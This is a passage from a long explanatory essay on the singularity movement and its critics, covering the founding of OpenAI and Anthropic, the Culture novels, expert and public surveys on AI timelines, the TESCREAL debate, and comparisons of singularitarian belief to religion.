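OpenAI began partly as a reaction to Google's purchase of DeepMind. Musk traces its founding to his quarrel with Page about whether machines should replace people. Sam Altman was influenced by *Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, the former Extropian. He recommended the book on his blog in early 2015, where he also wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The e-mail became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. When the two men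 and several researchers announced OpenAI that December, Thiel was among the donors who together pledged $1 billion.

Altman later called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to Alton's *The end is nigh*. But Yudkowsky thought that founding the company had greatly reduced humanity's chances of survival. He had spent years persuading clever and wealthy people that superintelligence was possible and might be close, and some of them concluded that they should build it before somebody worse did. He had looked for such people in 1999, but by 2015 he no longer wanted them to build it quickly.

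Two newer communities spread his ideas. The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a website he started in 2009 to teach clearer thinking, and many of them came to share his worries about AI. Effective altruists began with charities for the global poor, but an influential part of the movement adopted the same worries. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

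Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency trader who was then effective altruism's most famous donor, led the next round, and his companies supplied about $500 million of its $580 million. A court later convicted him of stealing his customers' money. These investments show what the funders cared about, but they are weaker evidence about the founders. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism".

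### Iain M. Banks and his readers

Science fiction was part of the movement from the beginning. More's apartment was full of it, Vinge wrote it, and many Extropians had read it since childhood. While studying for his doctorate, Hassabis read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy genius whom the military trains to save the human race. According to Mallaby, he felt that someone had finally written a book about him, an anecdote that tianpan.co (2026) calls half charming and half alarming.

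Iain M. Banks, a Scottish novelist who died in 2013, is the favourite science-fiction writer among the heads of AI and technology companies. His *Culture* novels describe an interstellar society without money or compulsory work, in which superintelligent machines called Minds run almost everything and are mostly kind. Banks was a socialist who disliked the very rich, so his popularity with billionaires has puzzled many critics.

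Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, collected what these readers have said about Banks. Hassabis called the series "the best picture" of life after AGI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used *The Player of Games* to argue that generous and cooperative values tend to win in the long run. Jeff Bezos called the series a personal favourite when Amazon planned to film it, and Mark Zuckerberg chose one of the novels for his public reading list. Musk described himself as a utopian anarchist of Banks's kind and named his family office Excession after another of the novels. Boucher and McAvan's summary also includes Altman, but in the article they cite only commentators who associate OpenAI with the books.

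The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan centre their explanation on Special Circumstances, the secret service of the Culture in Banks's novels, whose agents lie, manipulate and sometimes kill to make other societies better. They argue that the novels offer technology leaders a picture in which a wonderful future excuses the harm done to reach it and machines have replaced politics. Their evidence is a close reading of the novels and of public statements. They did not interview these leaders or show that any of them made a decision because of Banks, and they say that science fiction did not strictly determine what these leaders think.

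Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Few novels describe people living happily alongside machines far more intelligent than they are, so someone who builds such machines has an obvious reason to mention one of them in public. But Hassabis and Amodei cited Banks's novels when describing the future they hoped for, so for them the novels were at least a model of where AI should lead.

### People who doubted or left

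The movement had dissenters from early on. Some women left the Extropians list because of what Hughes describes as an adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argument. In 2000, More himself moderated the libertarian principles, replacing "spontaneous order" with an "open society" that allowed for the rule of law, but most people on the list remained libertarians.

Jamais Cascio, an American futurist, spoke at the 2007 summit and then lost patience with the idea. During the 2009 summit he appeared at a rival event in the back room of a bar. He still expected intelligent machines to come soon and to change society, but he rejected the "Singularity mythology" of a greater mind that people would become part of. In an interview with *Maisonneuve*, he said that many proponents seemed to dislike the body and the messiness of human relations, and so left out most of what makes people social beings.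 He said that "software is political" and expected people to keep shaping these machines, since people write the software.

Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist trained as a physicist, took almost the opposite position. Before the same summit he published a blog post called "I am a Singularitarian who does not believe in the Singularity", which started a long argument online. He still flew to New York as a gesture of support. He said he had grown up with Marxism, knew that technology was political, and was tired of critics who treated him as a naive science fiction fan. He could still be a singularitarian by Yudkowsky's definition, which was based on what people wanted and worked for, not what they predicted.

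The most public break was between Yudkowsky and Thiel, who had paid for much of his work. Thiel had worried in 2009 that the singularity would come too slowly, but by 2025 Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In lectures that year, Thiel argued that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be someone who wanted to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples, according to recordings that Gizmodo describes.

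Yudkowsky has since moved his *Singularitarian Principles* to a section of his website for obsolete writings. Few people still call themselves Singularitarians, though the futurist who wrote Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* has the word on his business card.

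## Are they a "super-elite", and whose interests does the idea serve?

The people who expect a singularity don't call themselves a "super-elite", and nobody else seems to have coined the label for them, though critics have come close. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, the writer R. U. Sirius interviews the philosopher Émile Torres, who thinks these ideas are dangerous mainly because of their influence on the very rich. Calling the believers a super-elite means accusing them of being few and powerful, of thinking they are cleverer than everyone else, and of claiming a right to decide humanity's future. Each accusation could be true without the others.

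### How unusual are their expectations?

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to a sample of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. They disagreed about 2030, as Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report:

| By 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
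| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work | 5% | More than half |
| Growth of the US economy implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The second and third rows cover only employed adults. For the last row, the researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model that Anthropic built. Even the public's figure is about twice the usual growth rate of the American economy.

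The 91 percent applies to the 1,334 employees who answered an internal poll. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary by Park (2026), reports that the 10,980 adults came from a voluntary online panel and that the researchers weighted their answers to match the population. Adults could answer "don't know", and the researchers left out those who did, 12 to 21 percent depending on the question. Staff had no such option, though they could skip a question. Among the adults counted, 39 percent expected a Nobel-level discovery, which would be about 33 percent of the whole sample if 15 percent answered "don't know". When the polling company repeated the question in September, the 39 percent had risen to 44 percent.

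A gap of 52 points is very large, but 39 percent of American adults is about 100 million people, which is too many for the expectation to define a small elite. The staff also don't seem to reason differently from the public about the consequences. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link between the two beliefs was about equally strong.

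A Nobel-level discovery is still much less than a singularity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers to a question closer to that idea. In April and May, the institute asked a panel of scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and forecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would rank with electricity, a 24 percent chance that it would rank with agriculture, and an 11 percent chance that it would rank with the rise of human beings, the top of the scale. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, while the public expected AI to matter less. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2 percent for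 accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency.

The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that it would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The experts also gave a 25 percent chance that it would arrive by 2039 if it came this century. Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a one in five chance by 2039, so the experts were far more cautious than Kurzweil but did not dismiss the idea.

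These dates need some care because the panel was predicting when more than half of its own members would agree that such a system existed, which could be some time after it was built. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report because of an error in how it presented a question of this kind. The panel's members also answered before most of the year's mathematical discoveries, and in Todd's scoring superforecasters had been among the groups that most underestimated AI.

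### What AI researchers think of the argument itself

Katja Grace and her colleagues asked researchers directly about the intelligence explosion. They described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Then they asked how likely it was that this argument was broadly correct. The first answers, published in 2017, came from people who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences:

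| Answer | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of them therefore gave the argument at least roughly even odds, while the rest thought it was probably wrong. When the team repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, slightly more than half of those asked gave it at least even odds. About one in seven of those invited took part, and only some of them got this question. Researchers interested in the subject may also be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

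The answers barely changed in seven years, even though language models improved enormously. But in 2023, AI agents were not yet doing much research. A later survey by METR (2025) focused on AI speeding up AI research, but it was a pilot with only eight experts and ten superforecasters, too few to represent either group. Researchers in the field have never all accepted Good's argument, but enough of them have long supported it that it is not the private belief of a small circle.

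The public and the experts differ more sharply over whether AI will be good for people. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2025, 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute found a narrower gap in 2026, when 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public expected a positive effect. The two organisations used different samples and wording, so the change may not mean that the public has become more hopeful.

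### Few and powerful

Far fewer people have the power to act on these expectations than hold them. A few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and a few dozen executives and large investors decide what those companies attempt. If one of the companies builds a dangerous system, people who never agreed to it will share the risk. In this sense the first accusation is accurate, and it fits Musk, Altman and Amodei well.

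But these men are powerful because they control money, computers and skilled staff. Someone who believes in the singularity but has none of these is as powerless as anyone else, and most of the movement has always been in that position, like the typical Extropian who paid $30 a year for a newsletter. Many people who build AI systems have never heard of the movement's ideas. If every believer changed his mind, the companies would still have a commercial reason to build machines that can do most paid work.

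### Cleverer than everyone else?

Ben Goertzel made the accusation of elitism from inside the movement. In his 2015 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he found an "elitist strain" in the background of the book and thought Yudkowsky expressed the same attitude openly. Goertzel had worked alongside Yudkowsky's institute for years and wanted to build superintelligent machines himself, but he objected to the idea that a small group of unusually careful thinkers understood the danger and everybody else was too foolish to be trusted with the technology.

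Yudkowsky's writing contains plenty of evidence for the charge of elitism. The 1999 invitation to the first singularitarian mailing list was for people with "brains", and much of his later work explains the errors he thinks other people make. He also started a community to teach clearer thinking. Its members would answer that they are trying to correct their own mistakes, and that the name of their website, LessWrong, implies only modest success. That is a fair reply, though people who practise noticing errors in reasoning may also get better at finding them in their opponents.

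Yudkowsky and Bostrom both argue that the difference between a dull person and Einstein, which seems vast to us, is tiny compared with the range of possible minds. On that view, a superintelligence would surpass the cleverest human by about as much as it surpassed everyone else. But the theory still ranks minds on a single scale, and people who think this way may rank each other too.

Forecasting records offer a partial test of whether the insiders see further than other people. In Todd's scoring, company leaders predicted recent AI progress better than the public or the superforecasters did. They had seen unreleased models and internal results, so their success may show only that they were better informed. Forecasting a test score is also a different skill from judging what sort of future would be good, so accurate forecasts give the insiders no special authority over which future to pursue.

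### A right to decide for everyone

Goertzel thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky's reasoning led to a disturbing conclusion, that it might be best for a small elite group to develop advanced AI in secret. He preferred open development, with many people working on many designs. The disagreement was partly about safety. Letting more groups work on the problem increases the danger if one careless group could destroy the world, but secrecy is also dangerous because a small group might use its machine to rule everyone else.

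In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, and neither he nor Yudkowsky claimed that the builders should impose their own wishes. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and act where those wishes agreed. His programmers would then have no more say in the outcome than a farmer in Peru. But the farmer would have had no say in whether to build the machine or in how it would work out what he would want.

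Open development has the same problem. Anyone who publishes a dangerous system decides for everyone who would have preferred not to have it. Goertzel's plan would spread the power to build such machines among more people, but it would give the rest of humanity no way to refuse.

Yudkowsky's position has also changed a lot since Goertzel wrote. He now wants governments to agree on an international ban on superintelligence, which would stop his friends and admirers along with everyone else. A ban affects everyone too, but governments can answer to voters, and a later government can repeal it. The accusation of secret rule by clever people fits Yudkowsky's views in the early 2000s better than his current campaign for a treaty.

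It fits the AI companies even better, since they already make such decisions. In late 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic (2026). Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, compared with 20 percent for the federal government and 43 percent for independent experts. Seventy-one percent wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. People who used AI every day, at work and at home, trusted the companies more but wanted government involvement just as much. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these results, but publishing them doesn't give the public a vote on how AI is developed.

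### The TESCREAL paper

The most ambitious attack on the movement is a 2024 paper by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in the journal *First Monday*. Gebru helped lead Google's AI ethics team until 2020 and then founded a research institute, DAIR. Torres once supported longtermism, the view that our effect on the distant future is one of the most important considerations in ethics, but later turned against it. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They treat the seven as a bundle because they share members, funders and a hope that technology will produce a far greater civilisation than ours.

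Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their answer: much of the motive comes from a set of values with roots in the British and American eugenics movement. Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human race by controlling who has children or what traits those children inherit. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes the two waves that Gebru and Torres distinguish. In the first, early in the twentieth century, governments tried to change whole populations, and some sterilised people by force. The second began late in the century, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of parents choosing their children's traits.

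The biologist Julian Huxley is a link between the first wave of eugenics and transhumanism, a word he popularised in a 1957 essay. Two years later he became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also quote later writers who worried about the intelligence of the population. In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. In a 1996 e-mail to the Extropians list, he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and called the e-mail disgusting.

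Other parts of the movement's history also show that some of its ideas descend from eugenics. Tsiolkovsky wanted a perfected humanity to remove the people he considered defective, and in 1962 Good hoped that specially bred human geniuses could take over if machines reached a limit. All these proposals share the idea that the world needs more intelligence and that somebody should produce it.

It is much harder to show that this ancestry shapes what AI companies do today. Huxley was also the first director of UNESCO and helped found the World Wildlife Fund, and nobody concludes from this that wildlife conservation is a eugenic project. Max More and the Extropians took up the word "transhumanism" three decades after Huxley's essay, and they were libertarians who opposed the kind of state control that the first wave of eugenics required. Bostrom played down dysgenic pressures in his 2002 paper,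 pointing out that measured IQ had been rising and that technology would make the issue irrelevant before genetic change had much effect. To link Huxley to today's AI companies, Gebru and Torres need evidence that people at each stage adopted the objectionable part of the earlier idea, and they have none for most AI engineers.

They don't claim that every believer is a eugenicist. Globaia, summarizing the paper for general readers, stresses that not everyone associated with these movements holds all their views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to the movements. But this qualification makes the theory difficult to test. If engineers can serve an ideology without believing in it or having heard of it, their opinions aren't evidence for or against the theory, and we need some other way to tell an ideological motive from an ordinary commercial one.

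Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. They point out that engineers normally test a product against its purpose, such as carrying a certain load for a bridge or treating a certain disease for a drug. A system meant to do anything has no such specification, so nobody can test it thoroughly. They therefore recommend building AI systems for specific, well-defined tasks. Anyone who worries about superintelligence could accept this argument, including people whom Gebru and Torres place in the bundle.

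### One bundle or several quarrels?

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives the most thorough reply. Brennan accepts that the concept is useful for explaining Silicon Valley to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he thinks it will kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cause deaths it could have prevented. They disagree sharply about what to do, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that our descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections.

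Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a shared programme. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to settle space or live forever. Torres also relies on alarming thought experiments, such as whether a tiny reduction in extinction risk could justify letting many living people die. Moral philosophers of every kind discuss such cases, often because the conclusion seems wrong and they want to find the faulty step. Brennan points out that there is little evidence that anyone in these movements has acted on the most extreme conclusions.

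Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud is an awkward case for effective altruism. Brennan replies that effective altruists condemned the fraud and that every large movement includes some people who do terrible things. This is a reasonable defence of the members. But a philosophy of maximising the good one does may especially attract someone looking for an excuse, and a movement that accepts very large donations needs to guard against that.

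Brennan goes too far in arguing that the real dispute is about facts, chiefly how likely AI is to kill us. For the same reduction in risk, someone who counts all possible future people should accept a far longer delay in life-saving technology than someone who counts only the living. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about the delay because they differ on which people count.

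Torres is open to a similar criticism. Brennan quotes Torres's calls to halt further technological innovation and end economic growth, and asks what would happen to premature babies and to disabled people who depend on machines. This is a good question about Torres's alternative, but someone could reject that alternative completely and still think Gebru and Torres were right about the AI companies.

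The supposed members now disagree publicly and bitterly. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to stop the race to superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, who used the name Beff Jezos online, founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement to speed it up. A theory that puts both men in one bundle may correctly describe the future they imagine, but it can't predict which laws they would support.

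### Who profits from the forecast?

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, argues in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever* that technology billionaires like these visions of the future because such visions turn the growth of their businesses into a moral duty. If the survival of humanity or the settlement of the galaxy depends on a company, its owners can present almost any obstacle, such as a tax, a regulation or a labour dispute, as a threat to everyone. He thinks the promised future also lets them treat complicated social problems as technical ones that their products will solve.

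Such a forecast can attract investment. Suppose investors see a 5 percent chance that a company will automate much of the world's paid work and become worth $20 trillion. That chance is worth $1 trillion today, even if the company makes no profit and the other 95 percent of outcomes are worth nothing. Persuading investors that the chance is 6 percent would add $200 billion. An ordinary product announcement could not add that much, so executives have a strong incentive to talk about a singularity whether or not they expect one. Musk, for example, made his promise of a "sentient sun" in a merger announcement.

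Predictions of disaster can work in much the same way, because a machine that might end the world must be very powerful. But warnings also frighten customers, attract regulators and give future plaintiffs something to quote in court. Oil and tobacco companies insisted for decades that their dangerous products were safe. An AI company that cared only about profit would more naturally do the same, while still promising that its machines would be powerful.

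The forecast also makes the outcome seem inevitable. Each company reasons that if it stopped, its competitors would carry on, so it would only ruin itself. When they all reason this way, the race continues even if they would all prefer to slow down. Altman made this argument to Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and they then strengthened it by founding a new competitor. Calling the outcome inevitable hides how much it depends on people's decisions, including those of the forecasters. Local opponents have already forced the cancellation of some data centres that were considered unstoppable.

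Critics, Gebru among them, also argue that talk of superintelligence distracts from the harm AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and poorly paid work labelling data. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in a 2025 study. In three online experiments, about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI. Those who read about existential risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. Anthropic's large survey had similar results. The most common fears were job loss (64 percent), dependence on AI for thinking (56 percent) and misinformation (52 percent).

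These results make it unlikely that such talk distracts the general public. It might still distract legislators and charitable foundations, because parliamentary time and charitable funds are limited, but an experiment with headlines can't measure that effect.

Becker's explanation also has to account for Good, Vinge and the early Extropians, who believed in the singularity when there was almost no money in it. Commercial interest can't explain why they had the idea, but it helps explain why a belief from a mailing list became a standard part of investor presentations.

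### The statement against Anthropic

The argument from interest gained its most prominent supporters in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

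The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described Anthropic's attempt to build self-improving AI as reckless. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) lists the group's more specific charges. Anthropic had presented recursive self-improvement to investors as one of its main advantages. In February it had dropped its promises to pause development on its own if its models became too dangerous. According to the organisers, it had also lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

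The signatories include Soares, Verdon and Torres, who signed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". Douglas Hofstadter and Bill McKibben, the two sceptics who spoke at the first Singularity Summit in 2006, also signed, as did several winners of the Nobel Prize and the Fields Medal. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories disagreed about almost everything, but all saw a danger in any company that persuades itself that its dominance serves "the greater good".

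Hendrycks's description covers the second and third accusations against the super-elite. People who think they are wiser than their competitors can conclude that they ought to win, and then that winning justifies giving up the restraints that made them wiser. Dropping the promise to pause is the best evidence that this has happened at Anthropic. The company's usual defence is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. Keeping a promise to stop while others continued would hand the lead to somebody who cares less. That argument could be correct, but it would also excuse nearly anything the company did to stay in front.

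Soares examined this defence the day after the statement appeared, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether it is wrong to build superintelligence more safely than a competitor would. But he argues that someone who takes on that responsibility, and earns billions of dollars from it, has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly force everyone to race. He thinks Anthropic's leaders aren't acting as if they believe what they say about the danger.

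The signatories have interests too. Hendrycks has advised xAI, Musk's competitor to Anthropic, and another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded it. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, depends on other developers releasing their models openly, which Anthropic doesn't do. If a motive were enough to discredit an argument, these connections would discredit the statement just as Anthropic's share price would discredit the company's forecasts.

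### Believers who want limits

Many believers ask governments to restrict their own field. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its supporters include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, which worry about superintelligence, as well as the American Federation of Teachers, the screen actors' union and the Congress of Christian Leaders. It would be strange for the people most afraid of superintelligence to try to restrain AI companies alongside trade unions if that fear were only a way to sell AI.

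The companies' own requests are harder to interpret. Anthropic has proposed compulsory independent safety tests for the most advanced models, and wants governments to be able to block or recall dangerous systems. These rules could hurt Anthropic, but they might also protect its position, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for safety tests far more easily than a new competitor can. The November statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

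A better sign of sincerity is support for a limit that would hurt the supporter more than others. Yudkowsky and Soares have no AI products to protect, but they also wouldn't lose a fortune if governments adopted their treaty. A company that kept a promise to stop while its competitors continued would put itself at a real disadvantage, which is why Anthropic's change of policy in February damaged its reputation so much among people who had believed in it.

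The forecasts may be true even if the people making them stand to gain from them, but that interest is a good reason to check the evidence instead of taking their word for it. Anyone with the right training can check a mathematical proof that a machine produced, whoever owns the machine. It is much harder to check how much AI is speeding up research inside a company. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment, so outsiders have to rely on the judgement of people with a great deal of money at stake.

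## Is belief in the singularity a religion?

Some versions of the belief have a lot in common with religion and others have very little. Ray Kurzweil expects people to live forever, the dead to return in some form and the universe to fulfil a purpose, but I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion includes none of this. Critics have compared the whole movement to a church or a cult since the 1990s, usually to dismiss its forecasts. The comparison helps explain why the idea attracts people, but it isn't evidence of whether machines will surpass us.

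### The rapture of the nerds

The best-known comparison of the singularity to a religion is the joke that it is "the rapture of the nerds". Many American evangelical Protestants believe in the Rapture, when Christ will suddenly take all true believers up to meet him in the air and everyone else will stay behind to face a time of disaster. The joke replaces the believers with programmers, who escape from their bodies.

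The phrase "the Rapture for nerds" goes back at least to *The Cassini Division* (1998), a novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod in which the nerds turn out to be right. Shalizi (1999) quoted it in a review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. MacLeod may not have invented it. In an online discussion, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), the novelist Charles Stross recalled MacLeod saying that he had picked it up elsewhere, but Stross couldn't remember where. Stross and Doctorow used it as the title of a joint book, and Doctorow admits that they took it from MacLeod.

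*The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, a post on the website of the religious magazine *First Things*, seriously compares the two beliefs. Written the day before a predicted Second Coming, it observes that believers expect both events at a specific moment and that both beliefs rest on faith. The first similarity is weaker than it looks. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, but his curves run smoothly through that year and show no moment when everything changes.

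Some people inside the movement had noticed a resemblance to religion before MacLeod's novel appeared. *Millennial 2000 meme* (Burkhead, 1996), a message to other Extropians, agreed that some momentous event was imminent, but its writer admitted he had felt this since he was a little boy, long before he knew anything about science or computers. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Robin Hanson's 1998 collection, one contributor warned that bright people whom society treats badly have often hoped for salvation outside it. He then said he thought a singularity was very likely because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept", referring to the rapid spread of weapons of mass destruction.

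These are two of the clearest examples of faith-like reasoning in the movement. Burkhead held his expectation before he had any evidence for it, and the other writer based his conclusion on what he could bear to believe. Neither shows how most believers reached their views.

### From dogma to cult

In September 2000 Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, published *One Half a Manifesto* on the website Edge. He objected to a set of linked beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". The first was that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality. He thought people who accepted this and four other beliefs would be ready for a "new eschatology", or doctrine about the end of the world.

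Lanier objected most deeply to the doctrine's sense of inevitability. He wrote that it shares a belief in "historical predestination" with some of history's worst ideologies, and he used Marxism as his example. He also thought it could become more powerful than any earlier religion, because its believers build technologies that everyone uses and their ideas get "a free ride" on these products.

In his reply, *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil agreed with at least one of Lanier's six objections, that some technologists wrongly dismiss subjective experience. He also reprinted excerpts from Lanier's essay on his own website. A closed sect would be unlikely to treat a critic this way. Anders Sandberg told a mailing list that there was a lot of "badly thought out fluff" on the subject, some of it his own.

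Lanier later argued that translation programs learn from examples produced by human translators, but if everyone credits "the AI", the money goes to whoever owns the computers. He compared this to people building pyramids for a god when the real beneficiaries were an elite. He could be right about who gets paid even if the singularity happens when predicted.

The science writer John Horgan has for many years used the word "cult" to describe belief in the singularity. In 2008 he debated Kurzweil at the Singularity Summit, and in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineers' magazine, he called the singularity an escapist and pseudoscientific fantasy. In a later column for *Scientific American*, "Singularity Schtick", he described the summit as "a revival meeting for the faithful". When *The New York Times* pointed to the accomplished people who believed in the singularity, he answered that he also knew accomplished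 Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation more credible.

In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) no longer finds belief in the singularity funny. ChatGPT had surprised him, and some of the world's richest men now held some version of the belief and had become close to President Trump.

Horgan is right that a belief can be false even when intelligent people hold it, but calling this one a cult is not evidence against it. The word usually implies that members obey a leader and are pressured not to leave. Most people who expect a singularity belong to no group, and Kurzweil and Yudkowsky have disagreed in public for more than twenty years. Horgan's factual argument is that science is making little progress on the hardest problems. In 2025 he still saw no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008, but he overlooked the immune therapies that have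 given some patients with advanced melanoma lasting remissions. Slow medical progress is a reason to doubt Kurzweil's promises of a longer life, but it is weak evidence about machines, which have improved faster than Horgan expected.

### Technology as a way back to Eden

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western technology and Christianity had developed together. Medieval monks, and later the English philosopher Francis Bacon, hoped that useful inventions would help people recover the perfection and power over nature that Adam had lost. Noble found the same hope among the people who built spacecraft and AI.

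In the nineteenth century, Christian hopes did not lead many people to imagine a technological end of the world. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no such fears in popular debate, even after trains and electric light had begun to change city life. The closest was a worry about running out of coal. Samuel Butler did expect machines to replace people, but he was an exception. Religion may have shaped the stories people tell about computers, but those stories also depended on machines that seemed able to think.

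Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, used religious language about AI well before the word "singularitarian" existed. According to Arc's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) compared AI to the golem, a clay figure that sacred words bring to life in Jewish legend. The comparison was a moral warning against using automation for private profit or nuclear war.

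### Matching the ancient texts

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) and *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compared popular books about robots, mainly by Hans Moravec and Kurzweil, with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation and the letters of Paul.

In the ancient texts, good people suffer in a world full of evil. God is about to defeat that evil and establish a new world, where they will live forever in glorified bodies. In the robotics books, people suffer because their bodies make them slow to learn, quick to forget and certain to die. Evolution is about to rescue them. They will copy their minds into machines and live forever in a virtual world. Computers there will simulate the dead so accurately that the dead will in effect return. Eventually, the whole cosmos will become a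 thinking machine. Both sets of writers regard the outcome as certain and good.

The match is closest for Moravec and Kurzweil. Geraci includes the British engineer Kevin Warwick in the same group, but Warwick expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

Geraci also claims that these beliefs result from Jewish and Christian ones, which is harder to establish. His main evidence is a contrast with Japan, where the native Shinto religion allows objects to have a sacred spirit. When Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed a ceremony. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them". In this tradition, robots belong in the present world, and people don't need them to escape it. But Japan differs from America in many ways besides religion, so this contrast alone can't show that religion is the cause.

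Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, considers the wish to transform human life ancient and common to many cultures. Chinese emperors, for example, paid alchemists to look for immortality before Christianity existed. The hope of living forever is therefore poor evidence by itself of Christian influence, though the whole sequence of a ruined world, a sudden rescue and new bodies is better evidence.

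Geraci also tried to find out who reads these books. He surveyed robot hobbyists through a robotics website, and 30 percent of respondents had read at least one of the books, though people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. When he visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. He concluded that robotics research mostly doesn't depend on such promises.

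Whether the movement counts as a religion depends partly on the definition. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's, that religion is how people work out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism clearly fits this definition, but so does much philosophy. A definition that required worship or a god would exclude most believers in the singularity, though a few would welcome the label or something close to it. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion.

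### A universe with a purpose again

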